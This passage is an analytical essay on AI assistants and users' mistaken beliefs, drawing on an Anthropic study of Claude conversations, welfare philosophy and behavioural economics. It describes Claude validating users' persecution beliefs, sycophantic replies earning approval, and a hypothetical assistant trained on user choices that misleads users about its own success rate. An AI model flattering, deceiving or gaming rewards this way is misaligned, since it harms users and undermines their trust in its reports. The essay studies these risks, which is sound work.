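Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study that used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to let the AI make personal decisions and write personal messages for them.

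Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate cases were more common, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. In some severe cases, Claude told people they were right to believe that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them.

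These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards. They are also approximate. Over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that is one level off can label a mild case as moderate.

Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had apparently acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. These last two groups were often identified by expressions of regret, so their low ratings are not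 surprising.

In the December conversations, most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, so asking them again a month later might produce another thumbs-up. A developer who relies on long-term satisfaction will learn most from people who immediately regretted sending a message Claude had written, and least from people still convinced that their neighbours are spying on them.

The high ratings do not prove that users liked being misled. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, which may also have contained good advice, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't. Differences between topics are a less likely explanation, since the same pattern appeared across topics.

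Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an AI to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose took over the user's judgement about as much as replies picked at random. This suggests that Anthropic's training signal neither simply reproduces the bias in users' ratings nor corrects it.

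### Different reasons for the same thumbs-up

The false beliefs in the Anthropic study were mostly about the world, such as what a partner felt or who was watching the user. Users may have found them more convincing because of what they believed about the AI. Conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority had more potential for distortion, and users in them were more likely to show signs of being misled. Some of these users addressed Claude as a mentor or said it knew better than they did. But people may also treat an AI as an authority because it agrees with them.

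To interpret approval, a developer would have to separate at least these possibilities:

| Why a user approves of a flattering reply | What should change her rating |
|---|---|
| She takes the praise as an honest assessment | Learning that the AI praises almost everyone |
| The reply supports a false belief about the world | Evidence about that belief |
| She wants to thank the chatbot and thinks the click goes no further | Learning that the click may be used in training |
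| It contains the answer she needed | Seeing the same answer without the praise |
| She enjoys praise, even when she knows it is exaggerated | None of these |

People can make the same choice with or without a false belief about the AI. Suppose two writers each choose between a flattering reply to a draft and a plain one, and the plain reply is worth 3 to both. The first writer gets 1 point of pleasure from any praise and another 5 if it is sincere. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is sincere, so the flattering reply is worth 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 to her. The second writer knows that the AI praises every draft, but she enjoys praise enough to value the flattering reply at 5 anyway. Under a softmax choice rule with β = 1, both choose the flattering reply 88% of the time. If the first writer learns that the AI gives every draft the same praise, the flattering reply is worth only 1 to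 her and she chooses it 12% of the time. The second writer already knew this, so her choices stay the same.

Shi and colleagues' interviews come close to this test, because participants saw both replies and could say which they preferred after recognising the manipulation. They still chose the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases (18.4%), and in 8 of the 25 cases involving flattery. One woman said she didn't entirely believe the chatbot's high estimate of her IQ but liked getting a definite number. Another participant at first found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised a user for stopping her medication, but felt deceived by that reply after reading the neutral one, which advised seeing a doctor.

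## Whether an AI should follow mistaken preferences or informed ones

A writer who picks a flattering reply because she thinks the praise is sincere would usually pick the plain one if she knew it wasn't. An AI that can tell this has to decide whether to act on the choice she made or the one she would make if informed. De Font-Reaulx similarly asks whether an AI should help a person smoke if he smokes only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves the answer to future work by engineers and philosophers.

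### Ends and means

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) calls a desire basic if a person wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if she wants it only for what it will bring. A false belief about an AI usually affects only instrumental desires. For example, Ruth books her own trips because she underestimates her AI assistant. She wants a correct booking and a free evening, and is wrong only about how to get them.

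An AI can help Ruth without guessing what a wiser version of her would want. Heathwood defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she actually wants for its own sake. Critics object that people often want things that are bad for them, such as a drink from a river they don't know is polluted. Heathwood replies that quenching her thirst does the drinker some good, but the illness that follows frustrates so many of her other desires that she would have been better off thirsty. His theory can therefore explain why drinking was bad for her by appealing only to desires she really has. Similarly, an AI can combine Ruth's own values with the true success rate to find that delegating is worth 9 to her and booking for herself is worth 4.

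The smoker is a less clear case because he presumably enjoys cigarettes for their own sake. Learning the truth would not make that pleasure less real, but it would reveal a harm he had not considered. False beliefs can also create tastes that outlast them. Someone who started booking her own trips out of distrust may come to enjoy it, as Anna does, and would still enjoy it after learning that the assistant is reliable.

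### A chatbot that seems to care

Suppose Nora talks to a chatbot every evening because she believes it cares about her. Experts disagree about whether a chatbot could care about anyone, but suppose this one doesn't.

Nora wants a friend who cares about her, and she wants this for its own sake. On Heathwood's theory, she gets it only if the chatbot really cares, so her desire goes unfulfilled every evening, however content she feels. But she probably also wants company and comfort for their own sake, and the conversations may well provide both.

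Correcting Ruth's belief gets her more of what she wanted, but Nora may end up with less if hers is corrected, because the chatbot can't start caring and the conversations may stop comforting her. Nora gains if she then finds a person who does care, or if the false belief was harming her in some way, for example by leading her to turn down invitations so she could spend the evening with the chatbot.

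### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information theories define a person's good as what she would want for her own life if she knew everything about her situation and the other lives open to her. Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) developed well-known versions. On Railton's version, as Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for a person if her fully informed self, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. A fully informed Ruth would already know the assistant's record and have no reason to look it up, but she would want the actual Ruth to look it up.

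Railton's version could have an awkward result in Nora's case. If her informed self knew that nobody else would keep her company, it might want her to go on believing that the chatbot cares.

The philosopher Connie Rosati makes two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first is that the informed self may be a different sort of person, whose wishes need not matter to the actual one. A tactless woman's informed self, for instance, would need empathy she lacks to understand how she hurts her friends, and she may not care what such an adviser wants for her. The second is that perhaps no single standpoint can take in all the options. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity is choosing what kind of person to become. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives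 would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer either.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the blogger Gwern, presents the argument as a set of alternatives. If the informed self does not live each possible life, it misses what only experience can teach. If it lives them one after another, it brings to each life memories the actual person would not have. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts at different stages may conflict, and it needs some way to weigh them. Gwern replies that these problems defeat the approach only if the informed self must never make a mistake, a standard no one applies to other ways of judging lives.

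These objections matter much less for Ruth, who needs to learn one number that won't change her character. Norlin makes a similar point about Rosati's arguments, which apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. They don't rule out theories that require only that she be calm and aware of the available information. It is fairly defensible for an AI to correct a few specific false beliefs, but not to claim to know what a user would want if she knew everything. Shemmer adds the useful restriction that the informed self's advice must depend on what it could reliably convey to the actual person.

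A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch, who asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should want to improve those desires first. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. The distinction between ends and means partly answers his question. Ruth's wish to book for herself is a means, and it resembles an ordinary watch because it depends on a fact about the assistant that she can get wrong. Her wish for a free evening is an end that does not depend on any such fact, so an AI has no similar reason to correct it.

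### How economists treat mistaken choices

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what those people choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still rely on choices even when a person's choices conflict. Roughly, they count option x as better than option y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule may not rank the two options. They propose setting aside any choice she made while she was wrong about her options, in the hope that the remaining choices agree.

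In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person chooses x when she hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If she was reading in a dark room, her choice of x is the better guide to what she prefers. Another example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would look instead at what they do when they are clearly paying attention to the traffic. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under suspect conditions and contradicts what the person chooses under better ones.

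In Ruth's case, a developer could set aside her decisions to do the booking herself and look at whether she accepts a finished, correct booking. However, Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options by the information available to her. Read strictly, their definition makes Ruth's choices suspect only if she could have found out the success rate, for example because the company published it.

Some people may have no reliable choices left to consult. For someone with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. This could serve Ruth badly if Anna were the substitute, because Anna wants something different. Anna would still look ideal for the role, since she knows the true success rate and books her own trips exactly as often as Ruth does.

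Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, try to infer people's preferences from their mistaken choices. They consider someone who has seen a fair coin land heads six times and believes that tails is now more likely. She asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Anyone who knows about her false belief can infer that she prefers blueberries.

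They find out about such beliefs by offering bets. To use their method with Ruth, a developer would draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and offer her a choice. She can bet that a booking will succeed, which wins her a dollar with probability 1 − r if it does, or bet that it will fail, which wins her a dollar with probability r if it does. If she thinks it has a 60% chance of success, she prefers the first bet as long as

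0.6 · (1 − r) > 0.4 · r

which is true whenever r is below 0.6. The value of r at which she switches bets is therefore the probability she believes in. The booking should be someone else's, because a person who may soon have to pay for a ruined trip could value the dollar more if the booking fails. Köszegi and Rabin point out the same problem with asking investors to bet on the stock market.

Even when we know that someone has made a mistake, we can't always tell what she wants. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. If she had underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide. If she knew how bad it would be but lost her resolve, her earlier choice may be better. If she had told an assistant to ignore any later change of mind, it would need to know which explanation was true.

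Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the idea that people have an inner rational self whose preferences emerge once their mistakes are corrected. This criticism is most serious for people who had no stable preference to begin with. Ruth's case is easier because she is wrong about a single checkable fact.

### What informed buyers wanted

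Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, measured how much people's choices of light bulbs change when they get better information. Compact fluorescent bulbs last longer than incandescent bulbs and cost less to run, but in 2010 Americans used them in only 28% of the household sockets that could take them. Buyers might not have known how much they could save, or they might have disliked the fluorescent bulbs.

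In the first experiment, 1,533 people from a nationwide American panel each had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or four incandescent ones. Both packages normally cost about $4. Most participants made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information, and made 15 more choices. The researchers then carried out one of the choices at random, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

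When the packages cost the same, about 77% of informed people chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the extra amount they would pay for it over the incandescent package by an average of $2.30. That is small compared with the $40 saving, and nearly a quarter of informed people still preferred the incandescent bulbs.

Allcott and Taubinsky then compared a subsidy for fluorescent bulbs with a ban on incandescent ones. They treated the effect of the information as the size of people's mistake. Suppose a $1 subsidy makes people switch who value the fluorescent bulb at 50 cents less than the alternative, and who would value it $2.11 more if they were informed. Each of them really gains $1.61. Three steps of the calculation show why the size of the intervention matters:

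| Step | Relative value of the fluorescent bulb to those who switch | Average mistake | Share of packages that switch | Change in welfare per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy to $1 | −$0.50 | $2.11 | 12.6% | +$0.20 |
| $3 subsidy to $4 | −$3.50 | $1.77 | 3.0% | −$0.05 |
| $10 subsidy to a ban | −$15 | $1.77 | 4.3% | −$0.57 |

The best subsidy was about $3, which produced a total gain of 26 cents per package. A ban produced a total loss of 44 cents, mostly because of the 4.3% of people in the last row. They chose incandescent bulbs at every price offered, so the −$15 is an assumption based on what they said they would pay. Replacing it with −$12 (and lowering the value for people at the other extreme to match) still gave a loss of 34 cents. The ban was beneficial in only two of the alternative scenarios, one of which added another bias that the information had not corrected.

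The main weakness, as Allcott and Taubinsky acknowledge, is the assumption that the information corrected people's mistakes and did nothing else. It did not correct all of them, since only about 30% of the treatment group gave roughly the right figure for the savings afterwards. The information had a 34% larger effect on that 30% than on the group as a whole.

In a second experiment, research assistants surveyed 1,087 customers in four shops and showed half of them the running costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. The information raised the fluorescent bulbs' market share by 0.4 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero, while an extra 20% discount raised it by about 10 points. The shops already displayed information about energy use, so customers may have had less to learn. Allcott and Taubinsky also show that market shares can stay the same even when many buyers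 are mistaken, because the mistakes may run in both directions or be too small to change what a person buys. A developer who counts how many users change their request after a correction could misjudge how mistaken those users were in the same way.

An AI that overrode everyone who asked for incandescent bulbs would, like the ban, help uninformed buyers but harm those who knew the costs and wanted the bulbs anyway.

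### Four ways to respond to a request

An AI that suspects a request is based on a false belief can obey it, reinterpret it, inform the user and ask again, or wait until the matter is clear. Suppose Elena once uploaded her wedding photographs to a chat. The assistant has no copies, but based on something she wrote, it estimates a 20% chance that she thinks it does. She might ask it to hide the album on her laptop, which she can easily undo, or to delete the photographs permanently.

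If the assistant obeys, it does exactly what she asked. If it reinterprets the request, it guesses that she wants to keep seeing the photographs. It therefore leaves the album visible in the first case, and in the second it saves a copy online before deleting the originals. If it informs her, it explains that it has no copies and asks whether to go ahead. If it holds back, it does nothing until it finds other evidence, such as a backup.

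Suppose that obeying costs Elena 1 point if she is mistaken and asked to hide the album, and 1,000 if she is mistaken and asked to delete the photographs. If she isn't mistaken, reinterpreting costs her 2 points when she asked to hide the album. When she asked for deletion it costs 20, because she may have wanted the photographs gone after a divorce and would now have a copy online. A question costs 0.5 and always settles the matter, and waiting costs 2. The average costs are:

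| Response | Hide the album | Delete the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 |
| Reinterpret | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| Inform and ask again | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold back | 2 | 2 |

The assistant should hide the album without asking, but it should ask before it deletes anything. In general, if q is the probability that she is mistaken, L the loss from obeying a mistaken request and c the cost of a question, asking is better than obeying when

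q · L > c

For the album, q has to be above 50%. For deletion, 0.05% is enough.

Reinterpreting a request is better than asking only when the assistant is more than 75% sure that Elena is mistaken, for the album, or more than 97.5% sure, for deletion. Even then it should tell her what it has done, or she won't know that the online copy exists. If the assistant can't reach her, holding back is the best response to the deletion request. But waiting can also be irreversible, for instance if she has asked it to accept an offer that expires tonight.

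If an assistant asked questions all day, the losses would add up. Elena would lose 20 points from forty questions, at 0.5 points each, about changes she could easily undo. She would probably also stop reading the questions carefully, and might then approve the deletion without noticing the warning.

Informing her lets her make the decision herself. Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that sometimes no single reward function suits both the world a user imagines and the real one, and informing the user can also help in those cases. If she learns that there are no copies and still wants the photographs gone, the assistant should delete them. Heathwood takes a similar view of someone who buys a gadget because of a late-night advert. If the buyer stays happy with it and can afford it, Heathwood says, it has made his life better, whatever others think of how he came to want it.

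### When the AI is the one that is wrong

The calculation for Elena assumes that the assistant is right about having no copies. But assistants make mistakes about themselves, like the chatbot that wrongly claimed to have set a reminder. An AI that is usually right can still be wrong in a large share of its disagreements with users, because users agree with it in many of the cases where it is right.

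Suppose an assistant is right about its own abilities 95% of the time, a user is right about them 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, only the assistant is right in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of cases, and only the user is right in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. When they disagree, the assistant is right only 9.5 / (9.5 + 4.5), or about 68%, of the time. That isn't enough to justify reinterpreting either of Elena's requests.

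Asking her doesn't fully solve this problem, because she may believe the assistant's mistaken correction. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, many people gave up a correct answer after an AI argued against it. The assistant should therefore offer evidence she can check herself, such as the page that lists her stored files. If it can't, it should say it is unsure.

### Rewards for changing people's beliefs

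The danger is greater if training rewards an AI for the choices people make after it has informed them. Suppose Ruth's assistant earns a reward whenever she delegates a trip. She originally believes the rate is 60% and delegates about 12% of her trips. If the assistant convinces her of the true rate of 95%, she delegates more than 99%, and both she and the assistant do better.

Now suppose the assistant succeeds only half the time. Delegating is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 to her, while booking for herself is still worth 4. If the assistant convinces her that it succeeds 95% of the time, she again delegates more than 99% of her trips and loses 4 points on each. The assistant earns the same reward as when the claim was true. It could also mislead her without lying, by showing her a list of its successful bookings. The experiment with the elf on slippery ground suggests that a few sentences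 can change people's beliefs considerably.

A developer can reduce this danger by rewarding corrections for their accuracy, regardless of what users choose afterwards. Allcott and Taubinsky's experiment also suggests a test. Some people in the treatment group read only about the savings, while others also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. The two versions had similar effects, which suggests that people weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. If an assistant's own account of its record persuaded users much more than an account that included its failures, the developer would have reason to suspect that the assistant was misleading them.

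An AI can also change which things people want for their own sake. Heathwood argues that an objectionable origin does not by itself make a desire defective. This is reasonable for a desire for a gadget, but it gives little protection against a system that could create a desire for praise in millions of people and then satisfy it. On his theory, they would be better off as long as they stayed satisfied and the praise did not frustrate their other desires. Under a full-information theory, it could at least matter whether they would still want the praise if they knew why they had come to want it.

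If training rewards Nora's chatbot for her return visits, it will favour replies that strengthen her belief that it cares. She is unlikely to ask whether this is true, because she has no doubt. The developer could ask new users, before they become attached, whether they would want the chatbot to correct them if they came to believe it cared about them. But Nora might say yes on her first day and later wish she hadn't, and the developer would then face the same difficulty as with the woman in labour.
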